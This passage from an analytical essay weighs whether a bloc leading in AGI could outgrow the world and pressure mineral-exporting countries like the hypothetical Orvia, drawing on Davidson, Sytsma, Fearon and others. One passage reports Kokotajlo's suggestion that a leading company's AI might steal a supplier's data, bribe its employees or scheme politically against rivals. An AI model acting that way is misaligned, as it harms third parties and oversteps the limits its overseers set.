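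The United States would remain well below the threshold under forecasts for AI short of AGI. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, examines whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates it collects of how much AI will raise GDP, mostly over ten years, range from about 1 to 45 per cent. Even if the United States gained the full 45 per cent and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from 25 to 33 per cent.

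The paper leaves AGI out of its scope, but it cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that growth would reach 45 per cent a year if AI could do every human task. At that rate output doubles in under two years, which is about as fast as Davidson's argument requires. A very successful version of the present AI boom would not produce enough growth for the argument to hold.

### What the leader cannot make itself

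No country makes everything it needs. Davidson gives the example that if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned about the lithography used to make chips. He supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut output by a factor of three everywhere. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and would outgrow the others after a painful period. Since both sides would know this, the leader might negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss and still let it outgrow the others. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the lost growth.

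This result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides lose equally. Suppose the leader has 60 and the others have 40, but the others make the magnets and refined metals that the leader cannot quickly replace. If the break divides the leader's output by 3 and theirs by only 1.5, they end up with about 27 to the leader's 20, and the growth equation now favours them. A bloc could therefore have most of the world's output and still be unable to manage alone because it lacks a few cheap materials. A sensible leader would stockpile before the break, which is easy with gallium but hard with helium.

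Davidson himself gives some weight to suppliers' bargaining power, pointing out in the forum comments that ASML could turn down the leading AI company's terms, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. In the terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, ASML has a good outside option for as long as it can wait.

### Keeping the technology at home

The objection that troubles Davidson most is that other countries would copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting existing technology. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, built on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing the model with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Competitors can also train their own AI on the output of any model that is for sale, and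 take apart any robot they can buy.

Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. AGI would make mental work cheap, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by working with foreign partners. Davidson imagines AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots then building more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

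A government that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to ban many sales its own companies wanted to make. Its country would gain a larger share of a smaller world economy, but its people would be poorer than they could have been. Davidson doubts that Americans would accept this just to dominate other democracies. He thinks it more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead. Davidson says he is more uncertain about this than about anything else in the essay.

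The White House has so far described nearly the opposite strategy. The Council of Economic Advisers writes of "establishing global dominance through technology exports" and mentions a European promise to buy $40bn of American AI chips. Exports on that scale might make other countries dependent, but they would also spread the computing capacity that Davidson's leader must hoard.

Davidson also considers an objection about precedent. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to begin. Davidson answers that they might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make promises they could not break. He puts more weight on a shared ideology that no smaller faction could claim for itself, and on the power of a single country's government to stop its own regions from breaking away. The point about government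 is persuasive, but ideology looks less dependable in an alliance whose strongest member discussed using its military to acquire Greenland.

### Could others copy fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks Davidson overrates copying. In a reply in the forum comments, which draws on his older essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he argues that spies, leakers and engineers who dismantle foreign products work at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, a product that took a competitor six months to copy would by then be the equivalent of 50 years out of date.

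Davidson responded that other countries would have AI too, perhaps six months behind, so their copying would also speed up. Kokotajlo countered that during such rapid progress, AI six months behind would be hopelessly uncompetitive. Davidson accepted that this was plausible for a while, but he expects the burst of software progress to run out eventually, after which other countries would have AI that is almost as good. If building up industry still took many years at that point, they would have time to catch up.

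So the disagreement is largely about how fast factories can multiply. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of machines and buildings would take about a year to double. Kokotajlo thinks there is between a 5 and 50 per cent chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months. Nobody has much evidence on this. Kokotajlo has said that his 2019 essay contained a big mistake, although he still relies on its section about leaks and spies.

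Kokotajlo's version is more favourable to the leader but less peaceful. He suggests that the leading company's AI could steal ASML's data or bribe its employees, and that it might use new weapons or political schemes to slow its competitors. He adds that a small country that outgrew the others would eventually have to turn its economic lead into control of territory, or expand into space, because the rest of the world would otherwise catch up. If that is right, such a country could not rely on trade indefinitely.

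### Is it coercion to leave others behind?

A leader that only keeps its newest technology to itself is not coercing anyone in the sense used here, because it makes no threat and demands nothing. Countries that never had the technology are no worse off than their recent dealings led them to expect, and no general rule obliges anyone to share inventions. On that reading, a leader that outgrows the rest of the world is no more coercive than a company that declines to license a patent. The American chip controls counted as denial rather than coercion for a similar reason.

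The plan looks more coercive once the leader starts to restrict trade. The leader might tell Orvia that twenty years of trade will end unless Orvia accepts terms that guarantee the leader's dominance. Judged against their recent dealings, that would be a threat, even if no treaty requires the trade to continue. Davidson's negotiated deal is similar, because the others would accept it only to avoid a threefold loss of output. The leader would also have to stop third countries from passing on its technology, as Washington did with Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools. It would then resemble Zimmerman's island employer, who stops anyone else from building a boat.

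Each answer is right about a different version of the plan. A bloc would not be coercive if it guarded its discoveries, kept selling ordinary goods and threatened no one. But its technology would then probably spread, for the reasons Davidson gives, so the more strictly a bloc avoids coercion, the less likely it is to outgrow everyone else.

Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily to stop the leader. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told him that this omission undermines the conclusion. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A forum commenter answered that such a large economic lead would eventually produce the technology to disable an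 opponent's nuclear forces. That may be right, but a leader that disabled another country's nuclear forces would no longer be growing peacefully.

### When would a lead last?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, models how an early lead in AGI could become permanent. The model follows the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their computing hardware. Using AI generates experience that improves it, and better AI spreads more widely. Copying and saturation work in the other direction. In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful, a lead grows instead of fading if

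βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own. If each gap would close by about 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. A lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, and grows if they are both 0.3, since their product is 0.09. It also grows if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, so that the gap in quality widens by itself.

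Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the lead faded. In the rest, it persisted but stayed small, with the leader about 30 per cent richer on average.

These figures are shares of random draws, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges from which the inputs were drawn. About five-eighths of the draws would have assumed that AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs produced a gap that large. The study is therefore much better evidence about what a lasting lead requires than about how likely one is.

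It also tests what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, its supply chains and its construction of new infrastructure. Among runs otherwise heading for a hundredfold gap, the package prevented that gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-accelerating AI, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. A country that refined the leader's rare earths might therefore be able to stop a leader that grew by building more data centres, but would have much less power over one whose AI was improving itself. This is only suggestive, because the model treats hardware as a single quantity and leaves out trade in minerals and parts. Sytsma also stresses that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance".

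The country with the best AI models may not gain the most from them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter article on the study of the same name, warns against treating DeepSeek's success as proof that China's economy will keep pace, since matching another country's models is not the same as matching its economic results. But CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that China could become much more productive by building AI into its leading industries, even if its best models and chips lag.

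In the Council of Economic Advisers' comparison of countries, the United States had a much clearer lead in hardware than in models. It had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, although the underlying data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months.

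### Would AI reduce the need for foreign minerals?

A bloc that needed fewer foreign materials would have less reason to threaten their owners. AI could help it find deposits, design substitutes and refine ore more cheaply. But AI will also increase demand for these materials. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an IEA estimate that by 2030 data centres alone could need over 10 per cent of today's gallium supply. In the worked example, the leader's output grows tenfold in 30 years. Even if it halved the materials in each unit of output, it would need five times as much material.

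Exploration is the most commercially advanced use of AI in mining. KoBold Metals, a Californian company that uses AI to search geological data, raised $537m in January 2025. Its best-known project is the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia. Earlier drilling had located the deposit, and KoBold's work helped to show how large and rich it was. Better searching can shorten the exploration stage, but KoBold still has to sink shafts and build a mine, so it does not expect to produce copper at Mingomba until the 2030s.

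AI has also started to propose new materials. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, a system that designs materials with specified properties. They asked it for a compound with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory in Shenzhen made one that measured 169. Later that year, a team at the University of New Hampshire used AI to extract data on more than 67,000 magnetic materials from scientific papers, and identified 25 compounds not previously known to stay magnetic at high temperatures. The team hopes such work will lead to magnets without rare earths. Neither project has yet given carmakers or toolmakers a replacement they can buy. Newer AI systems should speed up design, but manufacturers will still have to produce, test and certify the new materials.

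China's position is strongest in refining, and there is less evidence that AI has made refining much cheaper. If AI cut the running costs of a refinery outside the leading country by a fifth, the IEA's estimated cost gap of 50 per cent would shrink to 20 per cent, but established refiners could use the same AI to cut their own costs. A bloc that kept the better AI to itself would close part of the gap, but it would again be withholding technology.

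AGI that could run factories and build new ones would make a much bigger difference. The rare-earth metal and magnet plants planned outside China could handle little more than a third of the planned mines' output. If the number of plants could double every year, as Davidson's estimate for machines and buildings suggests, they could handle all of it in about 18 months. But the first robots would need motors, and most robot motors contain rare-earth magnets, so a bloc would probably depend most heavily on its existing suppliers just as its rapid growth began.

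### What the leader could offer in return

A bloc with most of the world's output could outbid anyone for minerals, but it would have to offer something the sellers wanted. Kokotajlo suggests that a leading country could sell medicines, films, games and software, and spend the proceeds on rare minerals and other materials. Buyers would learn little from these exports about how to build advanced factories. A country with few other customers for its minerals might be glad to accept such goods.

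China probably would not sell the bloc what it needs for money alone. At Busan it wanted policy concessions for its rare earths, not a higher price. A government that expects a customer to pull ahead of it also has a strong reason to stop selling while that would still hurt the customer. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower's measures worked better when the gap was small, which supports acting early. The bloc's plan to pull ahead could therefore provoke an embargo from the suppliers it depends on most.

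The bloc could persuade supplier countries to trade by sharing its technology. If it offered Orvia a robot factory in return for twenty years of gallium, Orvia would very likely agree. But Orvian engineers could then take the robots apart to learn how to copy them.

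## When would a dominant bloc gain more from force than from buying?

A bloc that offers Orvia a robot factory in exchange for gallium may be able to take the gallium by force instead. How much it is willing to offer depends partly on what it would lose by using force. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the standard way to think about this. It asks why states ever fight, since war harms both sides and they could avoid that harm by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

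In his example, two people are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Both do better with any split that gives them more than $30 each. The option of fighting limits the possible splits even if nobody fights, because neither person will accept less than $30.

### A deposit worth 100

Suppose a country called Orvia owns a mineral deposit worth 100 to the bloc but only 20 to Orvia, which has few factories that could use it. Seizing it would cost the bloc 90, including troops, sanctions and lost trade, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the deposit's value. The bloc would spend 90 to get 80, so it buys instead. Any price between 20 and 100 benefits both sides.

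If the cost of seizure falls to 30, seizing the deposit nets the bloc 50, so it will pay at most 50. If the cost falls to 5 and the fighting does no damage, seizure nets 95 and the bloc will pay at most 5. The deposit is worth 20 to Orvia unsold, so Orvia would never freely sell it for 5. But it may accept 5 if the bloc would otherwise seize the deposit.

The most the bloc will pay is therefore

C + dV

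where C is the cost of seizure, V is what the deposit is worth to the bloc, and d is the fraction of that value that seizure destroys. The price also cannot exceed V. Meierding's four obstacles to oil wars all raise either C or d.

| Cost of seizure | Value destroyed | Bloc's gain from seizure | Most the bloc will pay | Least Orvia will accept | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | −10 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
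| 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

If the two sides split the difference, the second row gives a price of 25, which is more than the deposit is worth to Orvia. Without the possibility of an invasion, Orvia would have got 60. The price could fall this far without any official mentioning troops, and an outside observer would see a sale that benefited both countries. Under the working definition here, the bloc coerces Orvia only if it makes a threat, and a hint from a diplomat would count as one. If nobody hints at anything, the bloc's power still lowers the price, and it is hard to say whether that wrongs Orvia.

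Some land purchases took place in similar conditions. Fearon notes that military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell Louisiana in 1803, though he also needed money. In 1845 President Polk sent an envoy to Mexico with authority to pay $25m or more for California and New Mexico, but Mexico refused to receive him. After winning the war that followed, the United States paid $15m for the land.

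If the bloc bought every time, there would be zero invasions in all three rows of the table, so a peaceful record is weak evidence that sellers consented freely. Prices are better evidence. If Orvia's gallium became cheaper after the bloc acquired new weapons, while sellers with nuclear weapons or strong allies still got the old price, fear of force would be a likely explanation. That would be hard to prove, because weak countries also get poor prices for other reasons, such as having few customers.

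### Why the two sides might still fight

On this logic, a bloc that could take what it needs with few losses would buy it at low prices rather than go to war. Fighting always brings some loss, so the bloc can never gain more from it than from the best deal it could get because others expect it to fight. War therefore needs another explanation, and Fearon finds two convincing.

Each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Orvia may have wired its refinery with explosives, which would make seizure much less attractive. But Orvia would claim to have done this even if it hadn't, so the bloc may decide that it is bluffing.

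Bargaining can also fail because states cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. If Orvia sells its only refinery, it has less to bargain with when the bloc asks for a port next year. Powell (2006) shows that bargaining can break down over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights. Selling a refinery or fab might affect a state's future bargaining power in a way that selling a shipment of gallium does not. Fearon adds that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to show others that it is hard to subdue.

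Commitment problems are especially serious when one side expects the other to become much stronger. Suppose two blocs are dividing minerals worth $100bn a year. Both value each year's share at 90 per cent of the one before, so the stream is worth $1,000bn in total. A war would settle the division permanently. The leader has a 50 per cent chance of winning if the war is fought now, and an 80 per cent chance from next year. Fighting would cost the follower $100bn.

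- If the follower fights now, it can expect half of $1,000bn less the cost, or $400bn.
- If it waits, the most the leader can give it this year is the whole $100bn. From next year the leader will leave it only as much as it could expect from fighting then, which is a fifth of $1,000bn less $100bn. That is worth $90bn today, so waiting brings in $190bn at most.

The follower attacks, even though both sides know the odds and there is a division that both prefer to war. The leader wants to promise a generous share for ever, but the follower knows that the leader will have no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". In this example, the follower would wait only if war cost it more than $400bn, as a nuclear war would.

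If a leader outgrew everyone else, as Davidson argues it could, power would shift much faster than this, and the follower would have a correspondingly stronger incentive to act early, by embargo or by force. Fearon suggests that the leader could reduce the danger by transferring some of the sources of its strength, which here might mean sharing chips or AI models.

A bloc may also fight to stop a rival from cornering a material. Fearon interprets the American-led war over Kuwait this way. With control of enough oil, Iraq could have demanded a great deal from the United States, even though it was never going to invade. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that war also becomes more likely when few institutions constrain a powerful state and the weaker state has only a small sphere of influence, and illustrates this with the Second World War. Japan in 1941 seems to fit,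 since it had little reason to trust any American promise to keep selling it oil.

### A mine, a refinery and a fab

How much value survives a seizure depends on what the bloc seizes and how it treats the people who work there. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Peter Liberman (1996) argues that ruthless occupation can be profitable, drawing on German occupations in both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Industrial workers cannot feed themselves from the land, so an occupier can tell them to work or starve. He attributes poor returns from conquest, as in Belgium during the First World War, to a lack of ruthlessness.

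Liberman deliberately left out the cost of the invasion and of other states' reactions. In the formula's terms, he argued that d can be low but made no such claim about C.

Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that Liberman's argument still holds for the most advanced economies. He suspects that Liberman's cases are biased, because conquerors tend to choose countries that will not resist much. Germany found France fairly easy to exploit, but it might have had far more trouble with Britain, which it never invaded. Liberman's only case from after 1945, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, is also his weakest. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked to learn that his country was subsidising its Eastern European allies by about $17bn a year.

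Brooks mainly argues that production has changed. An invader that captures a factory making car gearboxes must build or buy the rest of the car, and foreign customers will look for a safer supplier. Skilled people may flee, and machines are worth less without them. Investors avoid a country whose ruler can confiscate anything. Supervision is also harder, because a guard can see whether a labourer is digging but can't tell whether an engineer is thinking about the work. Brooks doesn't regard any of these points as decisive alone.

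They apply with very different force to the three main things a bloc might seize:

- Ore stays in the ground when the engineers leave, and a mine needs relatively few specialists, whom the conqueror can bring from home. Liberman's conclusion probably still holds for a mine in a country too weak to defend it.
- A bloc with its own refining industry could supply the operators and chemicals for a captured refinery, while one that lacked refineries in the first place would struggle.
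- A fab would suffer most, because even if the foreign parts and software kept arriving, small lapses could ruin its output. If resentful staff let the yield slip from 80 to 30 per cent, the fab would lose more than 60 per cent of its working chips without anyone breaking a machine.

To illustrate how this affects the price with invented figures, suppose the cost of seizing any of the three has fallen to 5.

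| Asset | Value lost in seizure | Most the bloc will pay if V is 100 | Most it will pay if V is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 10% | 15 | 25 |
| Refinery | 40% | 45 | 85 |
| Fab | 95% | 100 | 195 |

When the asset doubles in value, the most the fab's owner can charge rises by 95, but the most the mine's owner can charge rises by only 10. So if AI makes minerals more valuable, countries with undefended mines may receive little of the gain.

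The calculation assumes that the bloc wants to use what it seizes. A bloc that mainly wants to deprive its rival of chips might accept a ruined fab, so the fab's dependence on foreign parts and willing engineers would not protect its owner from such an attack.

Brooks also argues that states have less reason to conquer when their companies can invest abroad, as Chinese companies did in Congolese mines. Governments are now blocking such investment by one another's companies, as Greenland has done with Chinese investors. Screening investors is usually sensible, but it removes one of the alternatives to force.

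### What AI would do to the calculation

AI could make force easier to use. Autonomous drones could guard a mine without putting soldiers at risk, and soldiers' deaths are much of what turns voters against an occupation. AI could also make repression easier. Liberman thought in 1996 that bar codes, miniature microphones and computerised databases would help the police more than the resistance, and AI that can listen to every conversation strengthens his case considerably.

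Higher productivity does not automatically make conquest more profitable. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, point out that a more productive state needs to divert fewer assets to conquest but loses more output for each one it diverts. If AI made a bloc's machines ten times better at everything, an occupation might need a tenth as many of them, but each would otherwise have been doing ten times as much useful work. The bloc would give up the same amount of output as before. That loss falls only if AI improves fighting and policing more than mining, refining and manufacturing. Nobody knows whether it will, and defenders can also use drones.

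Speed also matters in a race between blocs. If a year's delay would halve the value of a material, a seizure that stops production for a year loses half that value even if it damages nothing. This favours buying, provided the seller delivers promptly. A supplier that uses export licences to slow its customers down, as China has done, makes the alternatives to buying from it more attractive. Force is one of them, but if the supplier is a nuclear power, the bloc would be far more likely to build its own refinery.

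AI might also weaken the protection that fabs get from depending on willing engineers. If AI and robots could run a captured fab, the invader would still need foreign parts but not the engineers. But a bloc with AI that good could probably build its own fabs before long. The dangerous period would be the years when it could run a captured fab but had not yet built enough new ones.

The owner can respond by making seizure more destructive. Suppose Orvia's deposit is worth 100 and a bloc could seize it at a cost of 5. If Orvia could reliably destroy 80 per cent of the deposit's value, the bloc would pay up to 85 for it instead of 5. Remote controls help because invaders cannot overpower an operator who is somewhere else. ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines in Taiwan remotely. But a bloc with much better AI might break into the controls before the owner could use them.

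Rivals may also make force less worthwhile. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to build AI that would let it dominate them, starting with spying and covert tampering and escalating if necessary to cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They think burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and the data centres would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

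This might stop a bloc from becoming dominant, but it offers Orvia much less protection. China might risk a crisis to disable an American superintelligence, or the United States to disable a Chinese one, but neither would necessarily do so over a third country's gallium refinery. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an intermediate stage, "subnuclear dominance", in which AI weapons let a state subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence. The nuclear powers could then still refuse the bloc's demands, but most mineral exporters could not. The bloc could dictate terms to everyone only if it reached the further stage of "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance.

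### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries will never build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Anton Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that these countries could lose nearly all their economic and political leverage, even if AI turns out to be safe. They would still suffer from AI-enabled crime and cheaper foreign competitors, but they might get the best models late or not at all. He says American companies and officials might restrict access because competitors can train their own models on the output of American ones, criminals can misuse the models, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone.

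In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group that initially included no foreign companies or governments. By late May, a few American companies had a two-month head start. Leicht thinks such a gap could compound as models get better at research and production.

Foreign users lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. On the 12th, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order came days after the latest versions launched. It covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's foreign employees, SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports. The company could not easily sort its users by nationality,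 so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Washington cited national security but did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports.

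The cut-off denied foreign countries access but did not coerce them, because Washington asked nothing of them. Leicht describes it as a way of settling a cybersecurity dispute with Anthropic. It lasted 18 days, and few foreign users can have depended on models that were only days old.

We can still learn a good deal from it about future leverage. A country can keep ten years' supply of gallium in a small room, but it cannot stockpile access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The main harm to the United States was that its own users lost the models too. If AI companies could verify who their customers were, a bloc could threaten to cut off a single country with little harm to itself. If Orvia's hospitals and power grid ran on the bloc's AI, the bloc might get the deposit for 5 without an army.

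Leicht warns countries against trying to become self-sufficient behind trade barriers, because he expects them to end up with second-rate AI and nothing that the leaders in AI want to buy. He recommends that they host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the models, and specialise in things that AI makes more valuable, such as ASML's machines and South Korean memory chips. He also includes German, Italian and Japanese manufacturing skills, because however good AI becomes, somebody will still have to make the robots and medicines it designs.

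This advice fits the figures for the mine and the fab. An invader would destroy the skills and relationships that make up the strongest bottlenecks, but a country whose only bottleneck is a deposit has something the bloc can take. The data-centre deals look less secure. Leicht argues that the United States would hesitate to break them because it would lose computing power it had paid for. But in June Washington was willing to make one of its own leading companies lose all its customers for those models, at least briefly. The host could also threaten to cut off the electricity, though a much stronger bloc might treat that as a reason to send troops.

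Leicht's warning depends on the best models staying well ahead of the rest. A cut-off would do less harm to a country that can run a free Chinese model only a few months behind them. Leicht doubts that free models will stay that close, because the cost of computing keeps rising and Chinese developers seem to be releasing fewer models openly. He also thinks a "good enough" model may be no use in cyber defence or financial trading, where it has to beat whatever the opponent is using.

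### Resources that nobody owns

A bloc could also acquire resources that nobody owns. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected the rest could in principle raise its output a billionfold, if it had enough materials to build the collectors. He suggests that a country could use a temporary lead to claim over 99.9 per cent of the solar system's resources and then keep them.

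He is unsure whether one country could claim a share of the sunlight so much larger than its share of the world economy. If a bloc with 60 per cent of world output could claim only 60 per cent of the sunlight, expanding into space would not increase its dominance. But expansion could still make its lead permanent. If AI had given the bloc 90 per cent of world output, and it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system before its growth slowed, the others could not catch up later.

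No present owner loses anything when a bloc collects sunlight that would otherwise go to waste, but philosophers have long debated whether that makes such taking fair. John Locke thought that people could take unowned things if they left "enough, and as good" for others. A bloc that claimed nearly all the Sun's output would fail that test. In 1974, Robert Nozick proposed a weaker condition, roughly that others must not end up worse off than if the thing had stayed open for anyone to use. A bloc could meet this condition more easily by selling some of the energy back to Earth at a low price, although countries that could have built their own collectors a decade later might still argue that they were worse off.

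Space law is not much clearer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both the United States and China have joined, forbids states to appropriate outer space, but it has no rules for dividing up sunlight. Since 2015, American law has let companies own what they extract from asteroids. A state could take a great deal without threatening anyone, as with the nodules on the Pacific floor.

Coercion would begin when somebody else tried to take a share. If Orvia sent up its own collectors and the bloc turned them back, the bloc would be imposing a blockade. If every good orbit was already full, the bloc would not need to turn anyone back, and Orvia would have to buy its energy from the only seller. The bloc would then resemble Zimmerman's island employer, except that this employer would have used up all the wood before anyone else thought of building a boat.

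Other countries would probably see this coming. If the leader took everything in space, a group with 40 per cent of today's output would be no poorer, but its share of the total would fall below a millionth of one per cent. That would be a far larger shift in power than the one in Fearon's model, so the others would have a strong reason to act before it happened. A peaceful division should be easy to find, because even a tenth of the Sun's energy would make the others vastly richer, but the leader would again find it hard to commit to one credibly. Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, but they would have to trust that promise long after they had lost any means of enforcing it.

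Abundant resources in space would also make deposits on Earth less valuable to the bloc. If it could get metals from asteroids, Orvia's deposit might be worth 2 to it instead of 100. The bloc would no longer offer Orvia's minimum price of 20, and it would gain from seizing the deposit only if doing so cost less than 2.

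## What could restrain a dominant bloc?

Nuclear weapons would probably protect the United States and China from each other, but countries like Orvia have none. They would have to rely on weaker restraints: the bloc's own promises, international law, the freedom of its customers to buy elsewhere, the bargaining power of countries that own minerals, and opposition inside the bloc. All of these have worked at some point, but most work only while the bloc needs something from others, and a large lead in AI would reduce that need.

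### Why a hegemon might limit itself

A dominant bloc that takes as much as it can may drive its customers away. Clayton and colleagues show this with a model of payment systems, which work better the more banks use them. Suppose banks in a country called Orvia earn $100m a year using the bloc's system. If the bloc suddenly cut them off, they would earn only $70m using Orvia's own system, which few banks use, so the bloc can demand $30m a year. Orvia expects this and bans the bloc's system. Its banks all switch to the domestic system, which improves until they earn $80m a year with it, and the bloc gets nothing.

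Now suppose the bloc can make a binding promise to take no more than a tenth of the banks' earnings. The banks keep $90m, so Orvia stays and the bloc collects $10m. A promise to take no more than a quarter would fail, because it would leave the banks with only $75m. In the simplest version of the model, every country abandons a hegemon that makes no promise, while in the general version countries only tend to move away. Clayton and colleagues interpret the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO) as promises of this kind that kept other countries inside an American-led system.

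In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) reached a similar view from history. A state that wins a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit everyone's power, including its own. After 1945 the United States built institutions more thoroughly than any earlier victor. It tried to keep as much freedom of action as possible, but weaker countries accepted its leadership partly because the institutions gave them some protection and a say. The best evidence is that Western Europe and Japan hardly tried to counterbalance the United States in the 1990s, even though the Soviet threat had gone and America's lead over its nearest rival was larger than any leading state's in three centuries.

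Ikenberry thinks democracies make more believable promises because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. If so, an American-led bloc's promises would be more believable than a Chinese-led one's, but recent American conduct does little to support this. In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said that the liberal international order had become more likely to collapse and that the Trump administration was trying to dismantle it. Even under a friendlier successor, other governments would know that a president like Trump could return. Others doubt that the restraint was ever real. Asian Century Institute's *After the unravelling* mentions Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's view that the order was always a fiction.

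The political scientist Stephen Walt uses the term "predatory hegemon" for a state that extracts concessions from its allies as well as its rivals. Such a state prefers a deal that makes it richer and its partners poorer to one in which both gain but the partners gain more. The hegemon in the payments model cares only about its own gain, not how much its partners gain, so the argument for self-restraint does not apply to a government that thinks as Walt describes.

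In Ikenberry's theory, a larger lead makes these bargains easier, because the leader can more easily give up immediate gains and weaker states want protection more. A big AI lead might therefore produce more self-restraint at first. But in 1945 the United States wanted allies and open markets, which it could not easily have created by force. A bloc whose machines did nearly all its work would want much less from other countries.

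The payments example shows how the incentive fades. If AI raised what Orvian banks could earn with the bloc's system to $1,000m, while the domestic system still gave them $80m, the bloc could keep Orvia by promising to take no more than 90 per cent of the earnings. If the bloc no longer wanted Orvia's money or its gallium, it would lose nothing when Orvia left and so would have no reason to promise anything. A promise is worth most if the bloc makes it while it still needs partners and gives somebody else the means to enforce it. Without enforcement, the bloc could break the promise once it no longer needed them, which is Fearon's commitment problem.

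### What the law forbids

The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The ban worked best over Kuwait in 1990, when the Council condemned Iraq's invasion the same day, imposed an embargo and later authorised the coalition to drive Iraq out. No permanent member vetoed these measures. Russia's veto prevented the Council from acting against its invasion of Ukraine, which the European Union calls "a manifest violation of the UN Charter" in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). The United States and China could protect their own blocs in the same way. Altman's work suggests that fear of war has done more than law to prevent conquest, and a dominant bloc would have less reason to fear war.

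A second rule concerns minerals directly. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and may nationalise foreign companies if they pay appropriate compensation. Oil producers relied on this when they took over their fields in the 1970s.

The principle of permanent sovereignty has been less useful against looting. Uganda's army occupied part of north-eastern Congo between 1998 and 2003, and its soldiers plundered gold and diamonds. The International Court of Justice accepted that permanent sovereignty was customary law but held that it did not cover looting by soldiers, and found Uganda responsible on other grounds. Congo asked for about $1bn for its resources, and in 2022 the court awarded it $60m. Uganda began to pay in instalments. But Congo could bring the case only because both countries had accepted the court's general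 jurisdiction, which neither the United States nor China accepts.

### The rare-earth ruling and its limits

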